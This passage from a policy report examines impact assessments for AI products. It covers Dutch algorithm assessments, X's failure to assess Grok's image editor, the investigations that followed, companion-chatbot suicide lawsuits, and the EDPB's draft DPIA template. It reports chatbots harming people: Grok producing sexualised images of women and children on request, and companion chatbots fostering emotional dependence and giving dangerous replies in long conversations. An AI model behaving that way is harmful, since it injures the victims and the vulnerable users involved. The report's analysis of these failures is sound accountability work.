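| Data and algorithm | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| Use of the results | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four of the ten IAMAs were of high quality, and the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. Three did not make clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which made it hard to judge later whether the algorithm was necessary. Teams understood the questions about bias differently, and some wrote about the quality of the data, as if good data could not be biased. When asked how open they could be about how the algorithm worked, several teams answered only "very open".

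In the human rights part, teams most often fell short on necessity, usually because they had not looked into alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. They also tended to describe effects from the organisation's point of view instead of the citizen's. Mixing people from different fields had worked well for the earlier parts but helped less here, because participants quickly fell back on their own interests or talked about how the algorithm would benefit people's rights.

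The six privacy assessments that came with the IAMAs were much more consistent in quality, ranging from reasonable to excellent. The same organisation could write a thorough privacy assessment and a hasty IAMA, which suggests that general carelessness was not the main problem. The officials had years of practice and guidance from regulators on privacy, but most had no specialist human rights lawyer, and only one organisation could afford to hire one. The interviewees said they did not know what a good answer on human rights looked like.

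These results probably make Dutch practice look better than it is. The ministry invited dozens of organisations, but only five agreed to supply documents, perhaps because those five were confident about their work. The sample of ten systems is also small. The country's public Algorithm Register reached its thousandth entry in July 2025, according to Digital Government, although many of those algorithms may not need an IAMA. The ten systems ranged from simple decision trees to generative AI, but the evaluators do not give separate results for each type. They also rated only whether an answer addressed the question and fitted the rest of the document, not whether it was true.

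The evaluators recommended a shorter form that puts more emphasis on human rights. All ten teams used the first version, so the results do not show how well the simpler version from February 2026 works.

### Would a better form help?

Many of the people in these studies wanted templates, checklists or worked examples. One official thought a checklist would help with risks that people might otherwise overlook. Another, in education, wanted the EU to offer an AI service that would interview the person doing the assessment, analyse the answers and produce the result.

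Both ideas are plausible. A list of rights would have reminded everyone who forgot the right to education, and a language model could follow up an answer such as "very open" with a request for details. But an official might also use a model to turn a thin answer into a page of fluent text, which would make the missing analysis harder to spot.

None of these studies tested either idea. A suitable experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give 60 teams the same description of a homework chatbot with 20 known problems. A third of the teams would use an ordinary DPIA form, a third a form that lists children's rights, and a third the ordinary form with help from a language model. The researchers would then count how many of the 20 problems each team found and how many nonexistent problems it reported.

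Wairimu and colleagues report that there is little robust evidence on the practical benefits of these assessments. According to earlier reviews they cite, many methods had undergone some evaluation, but organisations seldom used them. So even if an assessment form does well in an experiment, people who are used to their own spreadsheets may not adopt it.

Finding more problems also does not necessarily prevent harm. The interview studies are good evidence of how people work and of the limits of their expertise. Their criticisms of assessments are especially credible because many of the interviewees earn their living from them and have little reason to criticize them. But people's accounts of their own work cannot establish whether an assessment led a chatbot to treat anyone better. Wairimu and colleagues' interview guide included a question about whether an assessment had led to changes in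 the system, but they do not report a count of the answers.

Even the quality of the document may be a poor guide to whether the assessment changed the product. All the organisations, including those that filled in the IAMA badly, told Blijden and colleagues that it had started an ethical discussion. One team might drop a harmful feature after such a discussion without recording why, while another might complete every answer and change nothing. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the product before and after the assessment, and then track errors and complaints once people were using it.

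## Harms that appeared after launch

One way to judge an assessment is to compare it with the harm people later suffered. Two cases have enough of a public record to try this. In the first, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images on the social network X. The second concerns emotional dependence and self-harm among young users of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner.

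An assessment can fail in four ways:

- Nobody carries one out.
- The company does it only after launch.
- The company does it in time but misses the harm.
- The company names the harm but changes too little.

Each failure needs a different remedy. A legal duty to assess helps if nobody assessed the product, but not if a company documented the danger and launched anyway.

### Grok's image editor

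Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is in the same corporate group as X. Grok has been used on X since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late December 2025, X added a feature for altering images and videos. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that users found they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Most of the victims were women and girls. According to a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, abusers made illegal images of one of them from her school yearbook and homecoming photos.

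DW reports that Grok generated three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, and that tens of thousands of them appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 child abuse images and links it to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group estimated the number from a sample, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material, though some of these probably did. According to PoliticsHome, the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks such material, said it had found "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

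### The duty to assess a change before making it

Two laws on online platforms required X to consider such harms in advance. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these services must assess their "systemic risks" every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. Article 35 requires the services to reduce the risks, and Article 42 requires them to send their reports to the European Commission and later publish them. Outsiders can therefore read X's annual reports, whereas Snap never had to publish its DPIAs for My AI.

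The UK's Online Safety Act similarly requires a platform to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to update it before making any significant change to the service. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, the duty to assess took effect on 16 March 2025, nine months before X added the editing feature.

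The platform itself first judges whether a change is "significant" or "critical", much as a controller rates its own residual risk in a DPIA. A tool that lets any user alter a stranger's photograph and post the result publicly almost certainly qualifies.

The GDPR also applied, because a photograph of an identifiable person and a fake nude made from it are both personal data. If the editing feature was likely to create a high risk, X needed a DPIA before launch.

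### What X wrote in its risk reports

X has produced three annual reports under the DSA. Vergnolle examined them for a forthcoming study and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that it had the risk under control and classified the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

In the reports, X treated children as users and dealt with their protection mostly by checking ages and limiting their access to the platform. A girl whose yearbook photo someone feeds to Grok may have no account, so an age check would not protect her. A child rights impact assessment would have been more likely to include her, because it covers children who never use the product.

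Vergnolle studied how the companies and their software are connected and concluded that X had to assess all three variants of Grok, because each is either part of X's own service or a related system. X could argue that Grok is a separate service and didn't belong in the reports. Vergnolle's reasoning is convincing for the version that answers users inside X, but the findings come from an opinion article about an unpublished study, and no regulator has yet confirmed them.

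The missing entry also doesn't prove that X made no assessment. The latest annual report may predate the editing feature, although users could already generate images with Grok before December 2025, so at least one annual report should probably have covered image generation. X could also have written a separate assessment that the public has not seen. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists, among the possible breaches under investigation, a failure to produce and send a special report on Grok's functions before introducing them.

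### Four investigations without a ruling

Four authorities opened cases within about five weeks of each other. None is known to have decided whether X carried out the required assessments.

| Authority and law | What it is examining | Latest known status | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act; opened 12 January 2026 | Illegal content risk assessment and safety measures | Open; narrowed in October 2026, with no provisional finding by then | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
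| European Commission, DSA; opened 26 January 2026 | Assessment of Grok's functions, including before launch, and measures against the risks | Undecided in early December 2026 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| ICO, UK data protection law; opened 3 February 2026 | Lawful use of personal data and safeguards built into Grok | No view reached at the opening; later status unclear | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
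| Irish Data Protection Commission, GDPR; announced 17 February 2026 | Lawfulness, data protection by design and the DPIA duty | No published outcome found; status unclear | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

Ofcom acted first, contacting X on 5 January and giving it four days to explain how it was protecting users in the UK. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*), so it could investigate the network that spread the images but not the company that made the model. The ICO opened its investigation the same day and named both companies (ICO, 2026), because data protection law covers anyone who decides how to use personal data.

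Later that month Ofcom announced that it would also test the product. Researchers would use accounts and devices under Ofcom's control in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. The ICO's decision on My AI describes no comparable test. If Ofcom publishes the results, outsiders can compare them with X's own risk ratings.

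In October Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that accounts without a verified age could still open some age-restricted pornography in certain circumstances, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom then set aside X's duties to assess and reduce risks to children without making findings on them, so for now it will not determine whether X properly assessed the risks to its young users. The central question remains part of the case because child abuse images are illegal content.

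The Irish case is the most relevant to DPIAs, because Article 35 is among the provisions the Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining. The commission, which is X's lead data protection authority, was already investigating Grok when X launched the editing feature. In April 2025 it had opened an inquiry into how X used public posts to train the Grok models (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

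The Commission did not order an immediate change. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* attributes this to X's repeated attempts to adjust its filters. The Commission can still impose interim measures, accept binding promises or find a breach, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other parts of the DSA.

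### X's defence

X said publicly in January that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). xAI announced technical restrictions the same month. In November, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the company argued that offenders had deliberately broken its rules and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. xAI has also sued a user whom it accuses of making child abuse images.

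Predictable misuse is one of the main things a risk assessment should cover, and Vergnolle describes users getting results with simple text prompts. Before launch, a tester could have uploaded photographs of consenting adults and asked Grok in a few dozen ordinary ways to remove their clothes. If even five of fifty requests had succeeded, nobody could reasonably have called the risk low on a network of X's size. No assessment would have stopped every determined offender, and the people who made the images are still responsible for them.

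The later restrictions were also incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing an investigation by *Wired*, reports that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website in June. Dozens are far fewer than millions, and because the website is separate from X, the article can't establish how well the filters on X were working.

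In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX told investors about allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. It described these allegations as a risk to the company. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned of lawsuits and of losing access to some markets. Privacy professionals had complained to Wairimu and her colleagues about the same tendency to put the organisation's risks before other people's.

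More seriously, Virginia's lawsuit alleges that SpaceX saw a chance to profit by letting users make such images. SpaceX disputes the states' account, and no court has ruled on it. If the allegation is true, a better assessment form would have made little difference, because the company would have understood the harm and accepted it.

### Which failure fits Grok

The strongest evidence is that X did not assess the editing feature, at least in the reports it had to publish. There is also good evidence that X missed the harm, because it considered child abuse material in general but not a chatbot that could produce it on request. Nobody has published a late assessment of the feature, so the record doesn't support a claim that X assessed it too late.

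The available evidence does not yet show that X's assessors identified the danger and managers did too little about it. To establish that, a regulator or court would have to find an internal warning from before the launch. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Such a small team makes a careful assessment less likely, but its size isn't evidence that anyone gave a warning.

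The European Commission's case against Meta is a much clearer example of a company naming a risk without doing enough about it. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission says that Meta identified scam adverts as a risk in its first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram, yet the risk stayed largely unchanged. It also found the assessments too shallow, partly because Meta had not properly examined adverts that use AI-generated images of public figures to sell false investments. These findings are provisional, and Meta can reply.

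Other DSA cases suggest that the Commission will judge the content of X's risk assessment, not just check that one exists. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes two. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu after finding that its assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of the risks of its own service. In a provisional finding on children under 13, it called another Meta assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence. By those standards, a general statement that X has child abuse material under control would not be enough.

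Regulators can get companies to improve their assessments without fining them. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* notes that Snapchat materially improved its illegal content risk assessment after Ofcom intervened. As with Snap's fifth DPIA, though, the improved assessment is not evidence that the product became safer.

### Companion chatbots and the missing duty

In the United States, where families have brought the best-known lawsuits over companion chatbots, no federal law required companies to assess how a chatbot might affect children before releasing it. California passed a law in 2022 that would have required DPIAs for online services children were likely to use, but a federal court blocked it in September 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on the DPIA requirement because forcing companies to give their opinion on what content might harm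 children probably violated their freedom of speech.

Companies with users in Britain or the EU had to consider doing a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but a DPIA need not cover emotional dependence that arises without any misuse of data. Some chatbots that only talk to one user at a time also fall outside Britain's Online Safety Act, as Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains.

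The first major case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the app's characters and had become deeply attached to one. Garcia argued that the company had designed the characters to seem like real people and offered them to children without adequate protection. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

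In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it meant that no jury would decide whether the design had caused the death, and that the companies' internal risk documents would not be tested in open court.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleged that ChatGPT, a general assistant, had become their son's closest confidant. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its rules and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

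Both sides' figures could be correct. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, so a test that only checks for helpline mentions would miss those replies.

### What OpenAI had already noticed

OpenAI had written about part of this risk before Raine began using ChatGPT heavily. In August 2024, three months after releasing GPT-4o, it published a system card, a developer's own report on a model's safety. In a section on emotional reliance, OpenAI said it had observed early testers using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as a remark about their last day together. It warned that users might need less human contact as a result, and proposed further research.

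In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests already covered self-harm, but the company had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. An assessor who sent one alarming message in a new chat might therefore have missed the worse answer that a teenager would get after weeks of talking to the same chatbot.

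OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, so a tiny percentage in a risk table can represent a large number of users. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress, and some may have received useful help.

GPT-4o is the best-documented example in either case of a company naming a harm and changing too little. OpenAI called for research into emotional reliance in 2024 but did not make it part of its standard testing of new models until after the lawsuit. However, GPT-4o's system card is not one of the legally defined assessments and did not predict a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI may have taken steps that it never described.

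Snap listed over-reliance among teenagers in its fifth DPIA for My AI, almost nine months after launch. This is partly a case of a harm that appeared after launch, but it is also an example of a late assessment.

Nobody has published an assessment of Character.AI from before its release in 2022, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company did no assessment, did one that missed the harm, or identified the harm and released the product anyway.

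### The FTC's questions and the companies' changes

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harmful effects of their chatbots before and after launch, especially on children, and how they limit those effects. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement. That question is useful in an impact assessment because a company that earns more from longer chats has a reason not to help a lonely child log off.

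The orders were part of a study, so receiving one did not mean a company had broken the law. It is unclear whether the FTC has published any findings from the answers. xAI received its order about three months before X added the image editor, so it had already been required to explain how it tested for harm to children, though from companions rather than pictures.

Meanwhile the companies changed their products:

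- Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.
- OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued.
- Meta removed passages that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children from its internal rules for chatbots, after Reuters asked about them in August 2025.

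Character.AI's ban is the most far-reaching of the three changes, and the company attributed it partly to news reports and questions from regulators. Meta's rules are the most troubling because they were a written policy that staff had reviewed and approved. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. The company had considered how its chatbots should talk to children, and a careful reader should have rejected those passages in the first draft.

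The changes probably reduced some risks, but teenagers can still lie about their age, and none of the companies has published enough data to show how much the risks fell.

European law may soon make more of this visible. In August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT subject to the DSA's extra duties, as Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports. OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks, including those to mental well-being, and eventually publish a report. Smaller companion apps will not have to do this unless they grow to the same size.

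### How far hindsight can be trusted

Both cases are well known because something went badly wrong. If a developer found in testing that its image editor undressed people and fixed the problem before launch, there was no scandal and probably no public document. These two cases therefore don't show how often assessments fail.

Harms also look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Child Rights Connect listed 25 risks for its chatbot Advisy, and if one of them occurs, critics will wonder why its staff did not concentrate on that one. It is fairer to judge an assessment by what a competent assessor could have known at launch.

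Grok does badly on that test. In August 2025 The Verge reported that xAI's video generator had produced topless images of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. That was more than four months before X added the editing feature, and apps that undress people in photographs were already notorious. The warning about companion chatbots came after Character.AI had launched. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a companion chatbot for weeks. Character.AI's makers could not have used that report before launch, but they could have used it to review the product in the eleven months before Setzer's death.

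The other difficulty is that some assessments are unpublished. X may have a thorough assessment of Grok, a one-page form, or nothing. Regulators can settle this by publishing the date of each version and what it said about the harm, as the ICO did for Snap. Even then, it would be hard to say whether a better assessment would have prevented the harm, because someone at the company would still have had to delay the launch.

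## What the forms do not ask

X left Grok out of its published risk reports, although the law allowed and probably required X to include it. Other omissions come from the forms that assessors fill in.

The most important new form is the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft that regulators across the EU may soon use in common. The European Data Protection Board adopted it in March 2026 and opened it to public comment in April.

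### The European template, field by field

The template has seven parts:

- **Overview:** who is responsible, when the processing starts, why a DPIA is needed, what it leaves out and whether the controller will publish it.
- **Description:** the personal data, the purposes, the people concerned and each stage from collection to deletion.
- **Analysis:** the legal basis, retention periods, data quality and safeguards.
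- **Necessity and proportionality:** this part also covers harms that occur when everything works as planned.
- **Risks:** harms from accidents, faults and attacks, and the ratings for all risks before and after extra safeguards.
- **Consultation:** the data protection officer's advice and the views of the people concerned.
- **Decision:** abandon the plan, consult the regulator, approve the plan or approve it on conditions.

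None of the fields is about AI. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a guide to filling in the form, comes closest by listing "APIs and models" among the things a controller might use to process data. An assessor can still enter many of the risks of a generative AI product, but has to think of them first.

| Risk | Where it could go | What an assessor may overlook |
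|---|---|---|
| Invented facts about people | Data quality, accuracy safeguards, harms when all works as planned | Generated statements are also personal data |
| Memorised training data | Deletion, unauthorised access | The model may still contain data that the developer has deleted elsewhere |
| Manipulation | Harms when all works as planned | There is no prompt for it, and it may not depend on personal data |
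| Harm to non-users | Categories of people concerned | Some victims have no data in the product |
| Help with crime | Only where the crime involves personal data in the product | Most victims fall outside the form |

The first row shows that a form can have a suitable field and still miss the harm. Assessors must give a quality standard for each type of personal data they listed earlier. A school with a homework chatbot might list pupils' names and messages, then write that the names come from an accurate register. The assessment would miss a false story the chatbot told about a classmate unless someone had listed "statements the chatbot makes about people" as a type of data. The ICO and NHS England made a similar mistake when they used other forms to assess Copilot.

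Memorised data are harder for a buyer to assess. The form divides processing into collection, use, storage, sharing and deletion, which suits a database, but a language model may reproduce a phone number from its training text years after the developer deleted the original file. The school doesn't know what the training text contained, so it can only test the chatbot or ask the supplier.

The EDPB's form handles manipulation better than most. It tells assessors to look for risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", such as a companion chatbot using a teenager's earlier confessions to keep her talking. The form's division between planned operation and faults works less well for invented facts, because a language model produces them in the same way as correct answers. One team might treat them as a fault and another as normal operation. A third might leave them out because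 the people working on each part assumed the other part covered them.

The forms mostly have no place to record that a product could help someone commit a crime. If a man asks a chatbot when his neighbour leaves for work, the neighbour's data are involved, but if he asks how to open a common type of lock, the product may contain nothing about the neighbour.

Two of the draft's features would have improved the assessments of Copilot. Assessors must mark each safeguard as planned, partly in place or in place, and the last option requires evidence that the safeguard works. NHS England would have had to mark its new procedure for staff who change jobs as unfinished. The EDPB also expects evidence that the processing achieves its purpose and that the controller has considered alternatives. A controller may still count a planned safeguard when it rates the residual risk.

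### What the critics want, and where the draft stands

SURF, the Dutch cooperative that had tested Copilot, did not mention AI in its response to the draft. Gelpke, Brugman and Kornilova (2026), in *EDPB DPIA Template consultation*, ask on its behalf for more guidance on proportionality and on rating risks, which they say many organisations struggle with. They also want an option for overdue DPIAs, because many organisations have never done one for an existing activity or have let theirs go out of date.

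One of their suggestions would make the form worse for generative AI. They argue that accidents and attacks belong in a security assessment, since Article 35 concerns risks that result from the processing itself. That division may be tidy for an ordinary database, but when a chatbot reveals a user's conversation to someone else, the harm to that user is the same whether the cause was an attack, a bug or the design. Two teams with separate forms could also each leave the risk to the other.

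The d.pia.lab, a Brussels research group that studies impact assessments, welcomes the draft's structure and its attention to the people affected. It wants clearer criteria for likelihood, severity and acceptable risk, more consultation, and better links to the AI Act. It also recommends public collections of DPIA results and guidance for systems that an organisation uses in many activities, which would help with general-purpose assistants.

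Others proposed adding questions about AI. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, proposes a short prompt that would cover generative AI. *Proposal to add a conditional AI-specific subsection to the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026) contains eleven items, including the model's version, the data in prompts and answers, and whether the supplier may reuse that data for training. These items would have helped the British teams that assessed Copilot, but even this list has no item on manipulation or on AI helping people commit crimes.

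A longer form also has drawbacks. The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation* (2026) calls the board's draft template overly complex and says parts of it go beyond Article 35. Privacy Management Partners' *Public consultation on EDPB DPIA Template* (2026) says the draft focuses too much on legal classification and paperwork and too little on risks to people. Both could be right, since a team that spends two days on legal categories has less time to test the chatbot. The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* covers the AI system and the lawfulness of training, but it is 64 pages long. A short set of AI questions that appears only when relevant seems a better compromise.

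The consultation closed on 9 June 2026. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* reports that the board was reviewing the responses before adopting a final version, and there is no sign that it has adopted one. Once it does, national regulators will either use the template as their only form or make their own forms compatible with it, according to the EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment*.

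Controllers do not have to use the EDPB's DPIA template. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* explains that a proposed amendment to the GDPR could make a common template compulsory. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force. It was still under discussion in June, when the industry association DOT Europe (2026) supported the idea of a common template. The AI Act's form is also unfinished, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft questionnaire for FRIAs.

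### How a risk matrix can hide the largest harm

Assessors using the EDPB's template choose their own scales for likelihood and severity, usually with two to five levels. Scales this short can rank two risks in the wrong order. The table compares two invented risks, scored on the same three-by-three matrix as the homework chatbot.

| | Likely harm to thousands | Unlikely harm to millions |
|---|---|---|
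| Chance that it happens | 50% | 0.1% |
| People harmed if it does | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Expected number harmed | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Likelihood score | Probable (3) | Unlikely (1) |
| Severity score | Serious (3) | Serious (3) |
| Rating | 9, high | 3, medium |

The expected number is the chance multiplied by the number of people, which is the average if the same situation occurred many times. The second risk has twice the expected harm but a third of the score. If these were residual risks, the controller would have to consult the regulator about the first but not the second.

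The matrix goes wrong because it compresses the two scales differently. The first event is 500 times as likely, and its likelihood score is three times as high. The second would harm 1,000 times as many people, but both events get the top severity score, so the scores don't reflect that difference. Lowering the first risk's severity to "moderate" wouldn't help, since its overall score would still be six.

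An assessor could use scales on which each step is a tenfold increase, and add the steps instead of multiplying them. A 0.1% chance of harming ten million people then scores 4, because ten million is seven steps above one person and 0.1% is three steps below certainty. A 50% chance of harming ten thousand people scores about 3.7, because ten thousand is four steps up and 50% is about 0.3 of a step down, so the larger expected harm now ranks higher.

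This only works if the estimates are roughly right. Nobody can measure a 0.1% chance for a product that has existed for six months. If the true figure were 0.01%, the expected number would fall to 1,000 and the order would reverse. Experience corrects such estimates very slowly. If the chance is 0.1% a year, there is about a 90% chance that nothing will happen in a century, so an assessor who ignored the risk would probably seem to have been right.

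The EDPB has partly anticipated the problem. A footnote in the template allows assessors to reject a risk with very severe consequences no matter how unlikely it is, and the explainer treats a very large number of affected people as a reason to raise a rating. A careful assessor can therefore avoid the mistake. But the risk table has no column for how many people a harm could affect, and adding one would be easy.

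### The buyer assesses what the developer knows

A school that buys a chatbot has to explain its risks, but the developer has the training data and test results. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the same problem in the workplace. An employer remains responsible for a system that ranks its staff, but the data, documents and expertise needed to challenge a ranking may be spread across several companies.

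Organisations can share the work of an impact assessment, as the Dutch bodies did with Copilot. Gelpke and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority has endorsed the "reference DPIAs" that SURF carries out for its members.

The GDPR also requires processors to help controllers with their DPIAs (Rijo, *DPIA*, 2026). This duty covers a supplier's handling of its customers' data. Training is usually the developer's own processing and may need a separate DPIA, which is the question in Ireland's inquiry into Google's PaLM 2. Even if a separate DPIA is required, the buyer has no general right to read it. Shared assessments help where someone has the money and influence to carry them out, but they don't give a buyer access to the training data.

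### Harm without personal data

A DPIA starts from personal data, but a chatbot's answers can hurt people in many ways that don't involve personal data. Defenders of the DPIA can reply that the "rights and freedoms" it must consider go well beyond privacy. The explainer refers assessors to recital 75 of the GDPR, which mentions discrimination, damage to reputation and any other significant economic or social disadvantage. Snap was able to include loneliness in its final DPIA under existing law.

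The duty also applies widely. Rijo lists nine criteria that European regulators use to decide when a DPIA is necessary, and meeting two is usually enough. A chatbot for teenagers easily meets three, because the technology is new, the users are children, and they are likely to type in highly personal information. Regulators sometimes punish poor assessments. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona was fined under Article 35 after rating 14 of 17 risks as low.

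When a DPIA omits false accusations or a chatbot that exploits what it knows about a lonely user, the assessor usually could have included these harms. But while Article 35(1) concerns risks to "natural persons", which means anyone, the risk assessment required by Article 35(7) concerns "data subjects", the people whose data the controller uses. The template follows the narrower wording. Under the law, safeguards should also take account of "other persons concerned", so an assessor may look further, but a regulator could hardly fault a DPIA for leaving out an illustrator who lost work to an image generator, or the victim of a burglar who used a chatbot to learn about locks.

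Those are gaps in the law. A longer DPIA form would not close them properly, because the controller could object that the questions go beyond Article 35. Human rights and child rights assessments can cover such harms, but most companies do not have to carry them out.

### Each deployment on its own

An assessment of one organisation's chatbot would not show the combined risk from many organisations' chatbots. Suppose 1,000 organisations each introduce a chatbot, and each correctly estimates a 0.1% chance of a serious incident in the coming year. Every assessor can write "unlikely", but if the incidents are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will occur. If the chatbots all run on the same model, a single flaw could affect hundreds of organisations at once.

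Other effects build up without any incident. One school that teaches writing with a chatbot changes little, but if most schools do, a generation may learn to write differently. Electricity and water use adds up in the same way. Marciniak reports that a Chilean environmental court required the assessment of a data centre project in Cerrillos to consider climate effects. An office deciding whether to buy an AI assistant would find no field in a DPIA for its share of such effects, which would look negligible anyway.

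The reply is that other procedures can assess the total effect. Environmental assessments can cover data centres, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess their effects on society as a whole. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a service that identifies systemic risks under the DSA will probably need a DPIA as well. Article 35 of the GDPR allows one DPIA to cover a set of similar activities with similar high risks, so a ministry doesn't have to assess every office separately.

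This is a good reply for ChatGPT, which now falls under the Digital Services Act's extra duties. It is weaker for a model that reaches people through thousands of smaller products, each too small to have those duties. Someone would have to add up the effects across all of them, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act's rules on FRIAs requires a deployer to do this.

### Updates after the assessment

The GDPR already requires a review when the risk changes, and the draft template has a version history and a box for existing processing whose risks have changed. This reasonably answers the complaint that a DPIA describes a product on a single date, but the draft has no way to make sure someone notices the change. The objection came up repeatedly in the consultation. *DPIA Template Public Consultation* (2026), a letter to the EDPB's chair, criticises the absence of review periods and triggers, and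 TILT's *Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society’s contribution to the public consultation* (2026) recommends naming a person responsible for reopening the DPIA.

Generative AI makes this harder because, as an independent practitioner points out in *Public Consultation Submission* (2026), a model's outputs and their effects on people may change without any change in the data the organisation collects. A school could send the same messages to the same supplier for a year and receive answers from three different models. If it reviews its DPIA only when it collects new data, it will miss these changes.

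The practitioner wants organisations to record when each safeguard changed, so that a regulator can later tell which version was in place. CEDPO would require a review when new AI features are added. Both proposals are sensible, but a buyer can act on them only if the supplier announces its updates. A school could also put the same 100 test questions to the system every month. If wrong answers rose from two to nine, the school would have good reason to reopen its assessment, even if the supplier had announced no update.

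### Few people can read the results

The template has a box for whether the controller intends to publish the DPIA, and the controller may tick "no". The EDPB says publication may be good practice but warns against revealing sensitive information, such as security details. When controllers do not publish their DPIAs, researchers cannot compare companies' ratings, and a buyer may repeat a mistake that another organisation has already found.

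Companies have a fair argument for some secrecy, because an employee may be less willing to write that a safeguard doesn't work if a journalist or a claimant's lawyer will read it. Publication also doesn't guarantee a good assessment. X classified child abuse material as a low risk in a public report. But because the reports were public, Vergnolle could see that they left out Grok. A public summary of the main risks, ratings and tests would preserve most of that benefit, while the full document could stay with the company and the regulator.

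The GDPR already allows companies to publish their impact assessments, so secrecy is largely a matter of practice. Few companies have published voluntarily, despite having had years to do so. A legal duty to publish a summary would probably achieve more than another recommendation.

### What developers and outsiders evaluate

Buyers might be able to fill some gaps with the test results that developers publish alongside their models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this information exists. It scores 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on what they contain about seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

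A report scored 0 for no evaluation of a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. The table gives the average scores for five developers' release reports.

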